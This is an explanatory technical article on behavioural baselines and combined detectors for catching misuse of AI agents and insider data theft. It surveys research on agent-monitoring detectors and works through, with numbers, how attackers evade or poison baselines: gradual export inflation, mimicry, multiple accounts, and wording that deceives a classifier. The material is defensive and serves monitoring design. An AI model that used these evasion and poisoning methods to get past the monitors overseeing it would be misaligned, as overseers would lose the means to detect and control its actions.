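Looking normal on any of the first four features restricts what an attacker can do. An attacker can look normal on the last two just by rewording requests, so a baseline built on them adds little protection against someone who is already doing that. Even with the first four, the baseline and the classifier can fail together, because an attacker who knows the owner's habits may keep to small exports in office hours and also word the requests well.

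### The origin in intrusion detection

The idea of keeping a statistical profile of every user goes back to a general model of intrusion detection that Dorothy Denning published in 1987. Her system stores historical profiles, matches each new log entry with the right profile, updates that profile when necessary and reports anomalies. A separate set of rules detects known kinds of misuse.

SRI built two generations of this design. *A Real-Time Intrusion-Detection Expert System (IDES)* (Lunt, Tamaru and colleagues, 1992) describes the first, which learned the habits of users, groups and remote computers while expert rules looked for known attacks. Its successor, NIDES, kept both parts. SRI's *Next-Generation Intrusion-Detection Expert System (NIDES)* describes the rules and profiles as complementary detection units, and according to SRI's history of the project, a new component, the Resolver,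 combined their results.

The *NIDES Final Report* argues that explicit rules catch attacks on known vulnerabilities more efficiently than statistics do. Javitz and Valdes call the statistical part a system of last resort, for attacks that no rule describes and for insiders whose individual actions are all permitted. They give two examples of why neither rules nor statistics are enough alone. A user who suddenly opens unfamiliar directories triggers the statistical alarm, even with full permission to open them. But a user who routinely exploits a flaw to gain administrator rights does not trigger it, because that behaviour is normal for that user, so only a rule can catch the attack.

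Javitz and Valdes also had no collection of real attacks to test NIDES on, so they ran one user's ordinary activity through another user's profile, as if the first had logged in to the second's account, and counted the alarms. Any company can do this with its own logs. The test measures how well the baseline tells colleagues apart, so it is a fair simulation of a stolen account only if the thief behaves like a colleague. Javitz and Valdes report that NIDES performed very well in three environments but give no figures for this test.

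### A detector for AI agents, modelled on payment fraud

Banks look for payment fraud in patterns such as sudden bursts of activity or a first transfer to a new recipient. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, apply the same approach to AI agents. At each turn of a session, ordinary software calculates 42 features:

- 11 from the prompt, such as its length and suspicious keywords
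- 8 from the session so far, such as retries and refused actions
- 6 for the tool the agent proposes to use
- 6 for the context, such as the presence of untrusted content
- 11 for the sequence of actions, such as the number of turns between reading a sensitive file and sending something outside

A model made of 180 small decision trees combines them into a risk score before the agent acts.

The test used 12,000 interactions generated from templates and reserved a fifth of them for the final evaluation. The attacks spread the harmful part over two to four turns. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall into one number with a maximum of 1.

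| Detector | F1 | Attack sessions stopped | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 0.40 | 68% | 0.4 ms |
| Text classifier, current prompt only | 0.26 | 15% | 43 ms |
| Text classifier, last three turns | 0.71 | 77% | 43 ms |
| 42-feature detector | 0.76 | 92% | 4.6 ms |

Yu and colleagues also removed one group of features at a time. In that experiment, the full detector scored somewhat higher, with an F1 of 0.81 and 94 percent of attacks stopped. Without the prompt features, F1 fell to 0.75 and the detector stopped 87 percent of attacks. Without the sequence features, the figures were 0.68 and 76 percent. The detector therefore keeps most of its performance when it ignores the wording of the current prompt, although some remaining features, such as suspicious patterns in retrieved content, still come from text.

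The percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same team designed the attacks and the features, and several features match an attack template almost exactly. For example, one template consists of reading several sensitive files in a row and then sending them, and one feature measures the share of high-risk tools in the last three turns. Yu and colleagues themselves attribute the poor results of the single-prompt classifiers to how they built the data.

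False alarms would also be a problem where adversarial cases are rare. The detector had a precision of 90 percent and a recall of 66 percent. If about half of the test cases were adversarial, it flagged about 7 percent of the harmless ones. At that rate, if only one case in 100 were adversarial, about one flag in twelve would be correct.

The detector works per session, not per user. Its counts reset each session, and it checks whether a recipient or file is new against a single profile of harmless activity shared by all users. A recipient that is routine in the accounts department can therefore look normal in an engineer's session. An operator could replace the shared profile with one for each account, but Yu and colleagues did not test that.

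### Retrieving a user's own past for a language model

*LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) describes a system that also keeps a history for each user, but uses a language model to compare new activity with it. The system puts each user's log entries in order and divides them into short windows. For each window, it finds the three most similar among the same user's previous 500. A language model takes the current window and these three and produces a set of risk scores between 0 and 1, for instance for USB drive use or activity outside normal hours. A second model uses the sequence of scores to label each window as harmless or malicious. A user's first window has no earlier windows to compare it with, so the first model scores it without context.

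The team tested this on CERT r5.2, a simulated company with insider attacks, and on PicoDomain, a simulated network under a longer intrusion. They tried every combination of two open models, with and without retrieval. The table gives the F1 scores in percent.

| Model that writes the scores / model that labels | CERT, with history | CERT, without | PicoDomain, with history | PicoDomain, without |
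|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B / DeepSeek-R1 32B | 58.4 | 61.7 | 45.7 | 46.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B / Llama 3.1 8B | 60.5 | 62.3 | 50.2 | 50.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B / Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 60.9 | 48.2 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B / DeepSeek-R1 32B | 64.1 | 60.1 | 47.2 | 34.9 |

Retrieving the user's history improved performance when the smaller model wrote the risk scores, but slightly reduced it when the larger model did. Alghamdi and colleagues conclude that retrieval gives the weaker model a comparison it can't produce itself.

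F1 is misleading here because malicious windows made up 46 percent of the CERT test and 36 percent of the PicoDomain test. A detector that flagged every window would have an F1 of 63.1 percent on CERT and 53.5 percent on PicoDomain. The best arrangement scored one point higher than that on CERT and lower on PicoDomain. On CERT it caught 94 percent of the malicious windows, but its precision of 48.6 percent implies it also flagged about 86 percent of the harmless ones. Alghamdi and colleagues report a correlation between predictions and true labels of 0.146 on CERT and 0.004 on PicoDomain, where zero is no better than chance, and accept that the PicoDomain result is not evidence of reliable detection.

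Each window in the CERT test contains ten events and starts one event after the previous window, so consecutive windows share nine events. Unless the search for the closest match skips overlapping windows, it will often return the previous window, which may already contain part of the attack and so weaken the comparison.

This design is per user, but it still depends on a language model. The risk scores come from a model that reads log entries, some of which contain text an attacker can choose, such as file names or web addresses. That text can't affect a running count of exported records.

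### Surprise as a measure of deviation

Okta, a company that manages logins for other organisations, bases its existing risk scores on hand-designed features, such as whether an internet address is new for the user. It is also experimenting with a language model that reads the recent login events of one identity as text and estimates how likely each part of the next event is. The software first replaces random identifiers with placeholders, because nobody could predict them.

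The risk score depends on how badly the model predicted the event. If p is the probability that the model gave to a token, its surprise is −ln p. Most tokens in a log entry are fixed labels that the model predicts almost perfectly, and they would hide the few that matter. Okta therefore averages only the K most surprising tokens and calls the result Peak Perplexity:

exp( average of −ln p over the K most surprising tokens ).

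Suppose an entry has 50 tokens, and the model assigns a probability of 0.001 to the country, 0.01 to the operating system, and nearly 1 to each of the other 48. Averaging over all 50 tokens gives a perplexity of 1.26, barely above the minimum of 1. Peak Perplexity with K = 2 averages over only the two least likely tokens and is 316. Okta's example is an identity that logs in from the United States on a Windows computer and then opens an administration page from an Android phone in Chennai.

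This baseline is specific to each identity and can detect unusual combinations that separate averages miss. It uses login events instead of the wording of requests, so it is largely independent of a risk classifier, though an attacker can still choose some fields, such as the browser description a device sends. Okta describes the work as experimental, gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and intends the score to supplement its existing system.

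### What a baseline misses when its features are too coarse

Better features may improve a detector more than a better model of what is unusual. In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) compared three kinds of detector on 75 login scenarios that they created on one test computer. OpenSearch's statistical detector, which learns the normal pattern of measurements such as failed logins per interval, missed 74.5 percent of the anomalous scenarios. Wazuh, a rule-based system, missed 68.6 percent, and the language model Llama 3.1 8B missed 11.8 percent. On the 20 least obvious anomalies, OpenSearch caught 15 percent and Llama caught 80 percent.

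The reported percentages imply that OpenSearch raised no false alarms on the normal scenarios, so a lower threshold might have caught more. The comparison also favours the language model, which received a description of each scenario with seven behavioural cues, while OpenSearch received only changes in its measurements. Nobody tried to deceive the model through those descriptions. The baseline described one computer instead of each user, so the test provides little evidence of how a per-user baseline would have performed. It does show that a statistical detector can miss most of an attack that barely changes the quantities the detector measures.

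## How can an attacker evade or retrain a behavioural baseline?

An attacker who knows about a baseline can keep every request small enough to look normal. They can also send gradually larger requests until the baseline treats large ones as normal, which is called baseline poisoning.

### Why an average misses persistence

Suppose the software judges a series of requests by averaging their risk scores. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proves that persistence then adds nothing. If every request has the same score s and request i has weight wᵢ, the weighted average is

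Σ wᵢ·s / Σ wᵢ = s · (Σ wᵢ / Σ wᵢ) = s,

however many requests there are. When the scores differ, the average can't exceed the highest of them. An EWMA is also a weighted average, so someone whose requests never score above 0.65 can't reach a threshold of 0.7, even after 1,000 attempts.

Corll works on filters that sit between an application and a language model and can't call a model themselves. The filter looks for five kinds of suspicious behaviour in the user's messages, mostly through text patterns, and gives each kind a weight between 0.2 and 0.5. A message's score is the sum of the weights that apply, up to 1. With averaging, five of nine handwritten attacks scored between 0.3 and 0.5, although every user message in them matched a pattern. The replacement formula is

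score = P + 0.45·R + 0.15·(J − 1) + bonuses,

where P is the highest score of any message, R is the share of messages that match a pattern, and J is the number of different kinds found. One bonus adds 0.2 when scores keep rising, and another adds 0.7 when the user keeps resending nearly the same text. The filter cuts the total off at 1 and blocks the conversation at 0.7. If four messages each score 0.5 for the same kind of phrase, their average is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 + 0 = 0.95.

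On 10,654 conversations, 588 of them attacks, the formula caught 90.8 percent of the attacks and flagged 1.20 percent of the harmless conversations. If only one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, about one flag in 14 would be correct.

The recall figure probably overstates how many attacks the filter would catch in real use. Corll assembled nearly all the attacks from sentences that fit the filter's own categories. In the tuning test, raising the factor that is 0.45 in the formula from 0.375 to 0.400 lifted recall from 77.4 to 89.8 percent, because many of the assembled attacks had identical scores and crossed the threshold together. Corll reports tuning the formula on separate data, but the tuning results cover the same number of conversations and give the same scores as the final test. Recall was zero on two other collections, whose attacks proceed gradually in innocuous language.

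The formula still has part of the problem it was meant to solve, because R is itself an average, so 20 suspicious messages out of 20 score the same as four out of four. Harmless messages lower R, so a conversation in which 40 of 100 messages score 0.5 for one kind of phrase gets 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.68 and passes, unless a bonus applies. In 15 of the 54 missed attacks, harmless opening messages lowered R in this way. A CUSUM has no upper limit, because it adds up deviations without dividing by the number of requests.

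### Moving the limit upwards

In the record-export example, the baseline has an average of 20 records, a standard deviation of 5 and a λ of 0.1, and the software flags anything more than three standard deviations above the average. Suppose the employee makes one export a day, always of exactly the largest size that passes. (The calculation ignores rounding to whole records.)

If the operator fixes the standard deviation at 5, the limit is always 15 records above the average. Each export at the limit raises the average by 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 records, so after n exports the limit is

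35 + 1.5n.

The limit reaches 60 when n is at least 25 / 1.5, or 16.7. After 17 exports, the average is 45.5 and the limit is 60.5. An export of 60 records now passes, though it was eight standard deviations above the average at the start.

If the software learns the variance from the same exports, the limit rises much faster. Every export lies three standard deviations above the average, so its squared distance d² is 9v, and the variance update becomes

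new v = 0.9 × (v + 0.1 × 9v) = 1.71v.

The standard deviation therefore grows by 31 percent with every export.

| Exports at the limit | Average | Standard deviation | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 35.0 |
| 1 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 41.1 |
| 2 | 23.5 | 8.6 | 49.1 |
| 3 | 26.0 | 11.2 | 59.6 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 14.6 | 73.2 |

After three exports, the limit is just under 60, and the fourth raises it well above that. Twelve exports are enough for the 400-record request to get through, though it stood out clearly at the beginning. With a fixed standard deviation, that would take 244 exports.

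Excluding flagged exports from the baseline makes no difference, since the software flags none of these. The employee also takes extra records during the preparation, about 1,700 over the 12 exports instead of the usual 240.

### How far can poisoning go in theory?

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, study detectors that raise an alarm when an observation is farther than a radius r from the average. One of their update rules gives each new observation a weight of 1/n, which makes it an EWMA with λ = 1/n. They prove that the attacker does best by always placing the next observation exactly on the alarm line, in the direction of the target. After i observations, the average has moved by

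i / n radii.

In the export example with a fixed standard deviation, r is 15 and n is 10. Seventeen exports move the average by 1.7 radii, or 25.5 records, as in the calculation above.

A detector that keeps every observation is much harder to manipulate, because each new observation has less weight than the one before. If an attacker adds i observations to an initial n, the average moves by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. Starting from ten observations, an attacker would need at least 370 billion exports, instead of 244, before a request for 400 records passed. But such a detector also hardly adapts to legitimate changes in behaviour. Kloft and Laskov also considered detectors that replace the oldest observation, a random one or the most similar one with each new observation, and the attacker still made steady progress. In tests on real web traffic against a detector that replaced the most similar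 observation, poisoning succeeded after the attacker had added observations equal to at most 35 percent of the number the detector held.

The picture changes if the attacker supplies only a share ν of the observations. Honest observations keep pulling the average back, and its expected shift never exceeds

ν / (1 − ν) radii.

For an attacker who controls 10 percent of the traffic, that is 0.11 radii, however long the attack lasts. Kloft and Laskov calculated that the attacker would need to control between 5.5 and 15.2 percent of the traffic for 20 types of web attack. They simulated one type with a predicted minimum of 15.2 percent. The attack succeeded at 16 percent and failed at 14 percent.

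This cap protects a detector that learns from many people. A per-user baseline learns from one person, so an insider supplies every observation in their own baseline, ν is 1, and there is no cap. Learning from one employee's behaviour lets the baseline recognise an export that is unusual for that employee, but it also makes the baseline easy for that employee to retrain.

Kloft and Laskov suggest watching for a rise in false alarms, since a poisoned average moves away from honest behaviour. When the false alarm rate passes a set level, the software stops learning and restores a saved baseline. To use this defence, the export baseline would need an alarm for unusually small exports. With a fixed standard deviation, an export of 20 records is 5.1 standard deviations below the average after 17 exports, so a return to normal work would reveal the poisoning. If the standard deviation is learned,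 the same export is only 0.6 standard deviations below the average after four exports and would not look unusual.

### Poisoned network detectors

The attack also works on more complex detectors. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) tested it on a detector that monitored Abilene, an American research network. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main patterns in how traffic varied across the network's links, and flagged traffic that didn't fit them. The simulated attacker added meaningless traffic along the route of a planned attack so that the detector would learn to accept large swings there. This learned tolerance resembles the learned standard deviation in the export example.

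On clean data, the detector missed 4 percent of attacks. After a week in which the attacker increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 10 percent, it missed 24 percent. A slower version, called Boiling Frog, increased traffic by 5 percent each week. After three weeks, the attacker had a 50 percent chance of evading the detector.

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) proposes a defence based on robust statistics, which are less affected by extreme values. For example, a few very large values can change a mean a lot but usually change a median only a little. The detector replaces the variance with a measure based on medians and sets its alarm threshold differently. Under poisoning, it balanced missed attacks and false alarms much better than the variance-based detector, and it performed only slightly worse when there was no poisoning.

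A median helps only while most of the data are unmanipulated. In the network study, the attacker could add traffic but not remove or delay anyone else's. An employee who poisons their own baseline, however, replaces normal values with inflated ones, and once more than half of the recent exports are inflated, the median is inflated too.

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) reports that certain neural-network detectors for industrial control systems are robust to poisoning. Those detectors monitor many related measurements from a physical process, which probably constrain an attacker more than a single count of exported records does.

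### Slower, clipped and frozen baselines

A longer half-life slows the attack. The next table compares λ = 0.1 (a half-life of 6.6 exports) with the 30-day half-life that Javitz and Valdes recommend.

| Half-life | Standard deviation | Exports needed before 60 records pass | Before 400 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | Fixed at 5 | 17 | 244 |
| 6.6 | Learned | 4 | 12 |
| 30 | Fixed at 5 | 73 | about 1,060 |
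| 30 | Learned | 11 | 37 |

Fixing the standard deviation helps more than lengthening the half-life. An operator can also run both a fast and a slow baseline and flag any export that exceeds either limit. The attacker can then increase exports no faster than the slow baseline allows. However, the slow baseline also causes more false alarms when someone's work changes. An employee whose new job needs 50 records a day triggers the alarm for 7 days with the fast baseline and 30 with the slow one, assuming that reviewers approve the exports and the software then learns from them.

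Clipping limits how far one export can move the baseline. Suppose the software treats any export more than one standard deviation above the average as exactly one above. With a fixed standard deviation of 5, each export then raises the average by at most 0.5 records instead of 1.5, so the attacker needs 50 exports instead of 17 before an export of 60 records passes. The employee with the new job again waits 30 days.

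Clipping a learned variance requires more care. If the software clips deviations in both directions at one standard deviation, the squared deviation d² can never exceed the variance v, so the new variance is at most 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times the old one. The variance then shrinks with every export, including legitimate ones, until ordinary days set off alarms. Clipping at two standard deviations avoids this, but only raises the number of exports the attacker needs from four to seven.

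A frozen baseline can't be poisoned between updates. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends comparing current inputs with a trusted reference built from training data or a checked set of examples. With the export limit frozen at 35, the employee can still take 15 extra records a day, or 450 in 30 days, but can't increase that daily amount. The operator must eventually rebuild the baseline, which gives the attacker another chance to shift it. If the operator recalculates the average every 90 days and keeps the standard deviation at 5, an employee who always exports the maximum gets a limit of 50 after the first update and 65 after the second.

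### Learning only from reviewed requests

An operator can let the baseline learn only from exports that a person has approved. If reviewers saw only flagged exports, the baseline would exclude exports just below the limit, but it would also exclude ordinary days. Every approval would then add an unusually large value and raise the average by more than 1.5 records. Reviewers therefore also need to check a random sample of unflagged exports. In a company with 1,000 exports a day, a 10 percent sample adds 100 reviews daily. If reviewers approve everything, the sampling slows the poisoning by a factor of ten.

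*Nautilus Compass* (2026) detects when an AI agent drifts from its expected behaviour, and learns from alerts that users have marked as right or wrong. Before an update, it tests both the original reference and the proposed new one to catch a loss of accuracy. In a system that monitors employees, the person who caused an alert must not be the one who labels it.

An attacker can poison a classifier even when its training data is labelled correctly. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a malware classifier paired with a drift detector, a second model that picks out the programs least like the training data. In most of the experiments, reviewers inspect the 500 programs that have drifted furthest, out of about 4,100 or 6,200, depending on the dataset. The attacker submits harmless programs that share an unusual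 pattern of features. Reviewers label them correctly, but retraining on them can teach the models to treat that pattern as a sign of harmlessness, even in malware.

The same problem arises with exports. Each increase on the way from 35 to 60 records may have a genuine business reason, and a reviewer who judges the increases one by one has no grounds to reject any of them. Reviewers should therefore also see how far the baseline has moved over a longer period, such as the year to date.

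However, using too many poisoned samples can make attacks less likely to succeed, as Yang and colleagues found with one of the two drift detectors they tested. The model had to tell all those samples apart, so it placed them farther from ordinary harmless programs, where they looked like drift.

### Caps and fixed references

An absolute cap limits activity regardless of what the baseline has learned. With a personal cap of 50 records a day, even a fully poisoned baseline lets through at most 1,500 records per person in 30 days. People who occasionally need more will ask for exceptions.

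A CUSUM with a fixed reference gives a tighter bound. With a reference of 20 records, a standard deviation of 5, and the settings a = 0.5 and h = 5, the absence of an alarm over n days means that the employee exported at most

5 × (0.5n + 5) = 2.5n + 25

records more than the reference amount in that period. For 30 days that is 100 records, compared with 450 under the frozen daily limit.

If the reference follows the fast EWMA instead, the employee who always exports the maximum still triggers the CUSUM on the third export. But someone who stays half a standard deviation above the moving average adds nothing to the sum. With a fixed standard deviation, that person raises the average by 0.25 records a day and can export 60 after about 100 days.

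The bound covers only extra records. An employee who exports 20 records for a competitor instead of 20 for their job leaves the sum unchanged. A fixed reference also goes out of date, and any lasting increase in honest work will eventually trigger an alarm. Somebody then has to decide whether to raise the reference, and an attacker with a good explanation may persuade them to do it.

### Do tuned settings carry over?

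All these detectors have settings that it would be convenient to tune once and use everywhere. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested whether that works for detectors that monitor language models. It studied a model's accuracy in long conversations rather than users' behaviour, so the result is only a warning for user baselines.

Şenol gave models 100-turn tasks, such as keeping track of warehouse stock, and made the questions harder partway through some of them. The detection rules were developed on GPT-4o-mini and applied unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A CUSUM on accuracy detected the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. Another rule, which tracked the coherence of the model's reasoning, signalled in 11 and 16 of the 18, respectively. It also signalled in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations where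 the difficulty never changed.

The CUSUM failed partly because it averaged accuracy over 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although the earliest change came at turn 34. A version designed afterwards, with a fixed reference from the first 30 turns, found 14 and 15 of the 18 changes. But on Llama-3 it also raised false alarms in 3 of the 12 unchanged conversations, compared with none for GPT-4o-mini, whose data had been used to set the threshold.

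Users probably differ from one another at least as much as these models do, so one tested setting may not suit everyone. An operator should check the false-alarm rate separately for groups such as auditors and support staff.

Şenol also derives the smallest drop in accuracy that a simple test on a 20-turn average can detect. With an initial accuracy of 80 percent, a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detection, the test can detect only drops of about 24 percentage points or more from one conversation. Combining six conversations lowers this minimum to 10 points, and combining 18 lowers it to 5. The smallest detectable drop is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of conversations, which matters for attacks that use many accounts.

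### New accounts

An attacker with a new account doesn't need to poison a baseline gradually, because the account has no honest history to overcome. In the earlier peer-group example, a new employee could export up to 102 records on the first day, and exporting 20 lowered the next day's limit to about 42. If the employee exports 100 instead, the same formula gives an expected value of about 96 and a next-day limit of about 117. After five days at 100 records a day, the limit is still about 116.

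Şenol had a similar problem. When the models had to work from the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60 percent to about 10 percent within 20 turns, even when the questions got no harder. The decline began at the first turn, so the detectors had no healthy period to use as a reference.

The operator can set a low fixed cap for new accounts, and can also compare them with their group for longer before relying on their own history. Both measures inconvenience honest new users whose jobs involve large exports.

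### Work split over many accounts

An attacker with 27 accounts like the one in the example can take 400 records in one day without shifting any baseline. Each account exports 15 records more than its usual 20, which stays within both its own limit of 35 and the fixed limit of 500 on a single export.

Adding up exports across accounts can reveal increases that are too small to detect quickly in any one account. Suppose 20 accounts each export 2.5 extra records a day, which is half a standard deviation. Even the CUSUM with a fixed reference may not flag an increase that small for a long time. If the accounts' exports vary independently, their total has a standard deviation of 5 × √20 = 22.4 records. The 50 extra records a day are then 2.2 standard deviations, and a CUSUM on the total would flag them within days.

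It is hard to choose which accounts to add up. In a company with 1,000 employees, the total has a standard deviation of 158 records, so the same 50 extra records raise it by only 0.3 standard deviations. The operator needs to group accounts by something the attacker's accounts have in common, such as the recipient, the device or the customer table. Real exports also tend to rise together, such as at the end of a quarter, which widens the spread of any total and hides small thefts.

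### Stolen accounts and borrowed habits

A thief who shares an account with its owner has a harder time poisoning the baseline than an insider does, because the owner continues to supply honest requests. If the baseline learns from each request separately and the standard deviation is fixed, the limit by Kloft and Laskov applies. To make a request for 60 records pass, the thief has to move the average by 25 records, or 1.67 radii, which requires a share of

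ν ≥ 1.67 / (1 + 1.67),

or about 63 percent of all requests. A median gives similar protection as long as the thief makes fewer than half of the requests.

A baseline built on daily totals lacks this advantage, because the thief can add to the owner's exports every day and so influence every value the baseline learns. But daily totals are better at catching exports split into small pieces, so an operator has reason to keep both kinds of baseline.

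The thief can also imitate the owner without retraining the baseline. Kloft and Laskov call this a mimicry attack and leave it out of their analysis, but they assume that attackers know what the detector has learned, because anyone who can observe the same traffic can build nearly the same model. The thief can similarly approximate a stolen account's baseline if its sent mail and past exports show the owner's working hours, usual customer tables and typical amounts.

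A thief who imitates the owner's behaviour can take only a limited number of records. If the owner exports 20 records a day and the daily limit is 35, the thief can take about 15 a day. If the thief must also avoid triggering a CUSUM with a fixed reference, the total for the first month falls to about 100.

The recipient is the hardest part of an account's normal behaviour to imitate, because the records have to end up somewhere the attacker controls. An unfamiliar address stands out the first time, but a baseline that only checks whether the account has used it before will accept it from then on. The attacker could therefore send one harmless message to the address before exporting the records. The operator can prevent this by treating a recipient as new until it has a longer history or someone has approved it, but this means more reviews whenever the company gains a customer or supplier.

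## How should rules, classifier and baseline be combined?

The rule, the classifier and the baseline each either flag a request or do not. The company needs combination logic to turn these three signals into one decision. The choice of logic matters most when an attacker has manipulated one of the signals.

The rates in this table are illustrative. The last column applies when an attacker has found wording that makes the classifier give most malicious requests too low a score.

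| Signal | Recall | False-positive rate | Recall under manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 40% | 1% | 40% |
| Classifier | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Baseline | 50% | 5% | 50% |

The calculations assume that the signals are independent, meaning that among malicious requests, and separately among harmless ones, one signal firing does not change the probability that another fires.

### One alarm, two or all three

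Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the recalls of the three signals. The combined recall is

- any-of (at least one signal fires): 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)
- all-of (every signal fires): r₁r₂r₃
- two-of-three (at least two fire): r₁r₂ + r₁r₃ + r₂r₃ − 2r₁r₂r₃

In the last formula, each of the three products includes the case where all three signals fire, so their sum counts that case three times, and the final term removes two of those counts. The same formulas give the combined false-positive rate if r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the individual false-positive rates.

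Any-of logic misses an attack only when all three signals miss it, which happens 0.60 × 0.15 × 0.50 = 4.5 percent of the time. It therefore catches 95.5 percent of attacks but also flags 10.7 percent of harmless requests. Two-of-three catches 62.5 percent of attacks and flags only 0.35 percent of harmless requests. All-of catches 17 percent of attacks and raises almost no false alarms.

The vote catches fewer attacks than the classifier does alone, because the rules and the baseline each fail to flag at least half of the attacks, and the vote counts a missing flag as evidence that the input is harmless.

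When manipulation cuts the classifier's recall to 10 percent, overall recall falls to 73 percent under any-of and 25 percent under two-of-three. In the request for 400 records, for example, the baseline fires because the export is far above the employee's average, but the rule doesn't because the request is below its 500-record threshold. Two-of-three therefore sends the request to review only if the classifier fires. The plausible business reason deceives the classifier, which would otherwise have fired, so the request isn't reviewed. If the classifier never fired, two-of-three would catch an attack only when the rules and the baseline both fired, or 20 percent of the time. Any-of would still catch 70 percent of attacks, because it needs only one signal to fire.

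These figures assume that the attacker manipulates only the classifier. Someone who also keeps to the owner's habits gets past any-of logic too.

### Weighted sums and risk floors

A weighted sum gives each signal a weight w and flags the request if the total reaches a threshold τ:

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ ≥ τ,

where u is 1 if the signal fires and 0 if it doesn't. The combined recall is the total probability of all the patterns that reach τ. Suppose the rules and the baseline have weights of 0.25, the classifier has 0.5, and τ is 0.5. The classifier can then flag a request alone, while the other two have to agree. With r₂ as the classifier's recall, the formula is

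r₂ + (1 − r₂)r₁r₃.

Operators often add the classifier's score to the sum instead of a yes or no, and then a rule that fires no longer guarantees a review, because an attacker's wording can lower the score. Suppose an auditor's account requests 600 records. The rule fires and adds 0.25, and the baseline adds nothing because large exports are normal for this account. A classifier score of 0.6 adds 0.30, so the total is 0.55 and the request goes to review. If the attacker's wording lowers the score to 0.3, the classifier adds only 0.15, so the total is 0.40 and the export runs without review.

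A risk floor keeps that guarantee. It is a minimum risk level that the classifier may raise but not lower:

final score = max( s(x), b(x) ),

where b(x) is the floor for request x. If the rule sets a floor of 0.7 for exports above 500 records, a classifier score of 0.05 becomes 0.7 and a score of 0.95 stays at 0.95. The maximum reaches the threshold exactly when either the score or the floor does, so a floor at or above the threshold works like any-of logic. With a floor set by the rules alone, recall can never fall below the 40 percent that the rules catch themselves. If the baseline sets a floor as well, the error rates are those of any-of with all three signals.

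The floor also keeps more information than a plain alarm. An operator might review requests that score at least 0.7 and block those that score at least 0.9. The rule's floor would then guarantee a review, and the classifier could still raise the score enough to block the request. A floor of 0.5 would not affect either decision, but it could trigger a milder response, such as asking the user to log in again.

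### Cascades and human review

In a cascade, an early check decides the obvious cases and passes the rest on. If the early checks can only flag requests, the error rates are the same as with any-of, but the operator doesn't have to run later checks on requests already flagged. If an early check can also clear requests, later checks never run on the ones it clears.

Suppose the rules run first and flag whatever they match. The classifier then flags scores of 0.7 or more and clears scores below 0.3, and the baseline decides the cases in between. With H as the share of malicious requests that score high and I as the share in between, recall is

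r₁ + (1 − r₁)(H + I·r₃).

In the illustration, the classifier gives 85 percent of malicious requests a high score and 10 percent a middle score. It gives 5 percent of harmless requests a high score and 15 percent a middle score. When it is manipulated, it gives only 10 percent of malicious requests a high score and 10 percent a middle score, and clears the other 80 percent.

| Combination | Recall | False-positive rate | Recall under manipulation |
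|---|---|---|---|
| Any-of | 95.5% | 10.7% | 73% |
| Cascade | 94% | 6.7% | 49% |
| Risk floor set by the rules | 91% | 6.0% | 46% |
| Weighted sum | 88% | 5.0% | 28% |
| Two-of-three | 62.5% | 0.35% | 25% |
| All-of | 17% | 0.0025% | 2% |

The cascade catches nearly as many ordinary attacks as any-of does, and raises over a third fewer false alarms. But when attackers manipulate the classifier, the cascade loses almost half of its recall, because the classifier clears requests that the baseline would have flagged. A classifier that reads an attacker's text should therefore not be able to clear a request before the other checks have run.

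If flagged requests are escalated to a reviewer who stops a share h of the malicious ones, the share of attacks stopped overall is h times the recall. With h at 90 percent, any-of stops 86 percent of attacks instead of 95.5 percent. Reviewers also undo many false alarms, so the share of harmless requests blocked is the false-positive rate times the share of false alarms that reviewers uphold.

An operator with enough reviewers can combine any-of with the vote by sending a request to review when one signal fires and blocking it when two do. In the illustration, this policy automatically blocks 62.5 percent of attacks and only 0.35 percent of harmless requests, and it sends another 33 percent of attacks to review. When attackers manipulate the classifier, the policy blocks 25 percent of attacks and sends 48 percent to review. A deceived classifier can turn a block into a review, but it can't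 make a request run without review when another signal has fired.

### The likelihood-ratio rule

The weights of 0.25 and 0.5 were arbitrary. Chair and Varshney (1986) showed how to derive the best weights from each signal's error rates. A signal with recall r and false-positive rate f contributes

- ln( r / f ) if it fires,
- ln( (1 − r) / (1 − f) ) if it stays silent.

Each term is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the signal's behaviour is for malicious and for harmless requests. The software adds the three terms and flags the request if the total is at least

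ln( (P₀ / P₁) · (c / d) ),

where P₁ and P₀ are the shares of malicious and harmless requests, c is the cost of a needless review and d the cost of a missed attack. *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016) uses the rule to detect sepsis in newborn babies. *Active Authentication on Mobile Devices* (2015) applies it to signals closer to a behavioural baseline, namely a phone user's writing style, app use, web browsing and location.

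| Signal | If it fires | If it is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | +3.69 | −0.50 |
| Classifier | +2.83 | −1.85 |
| Baseline | +2.30 | −0.64 |
| Classifier under manipulation | +0.69 | −0.05 |

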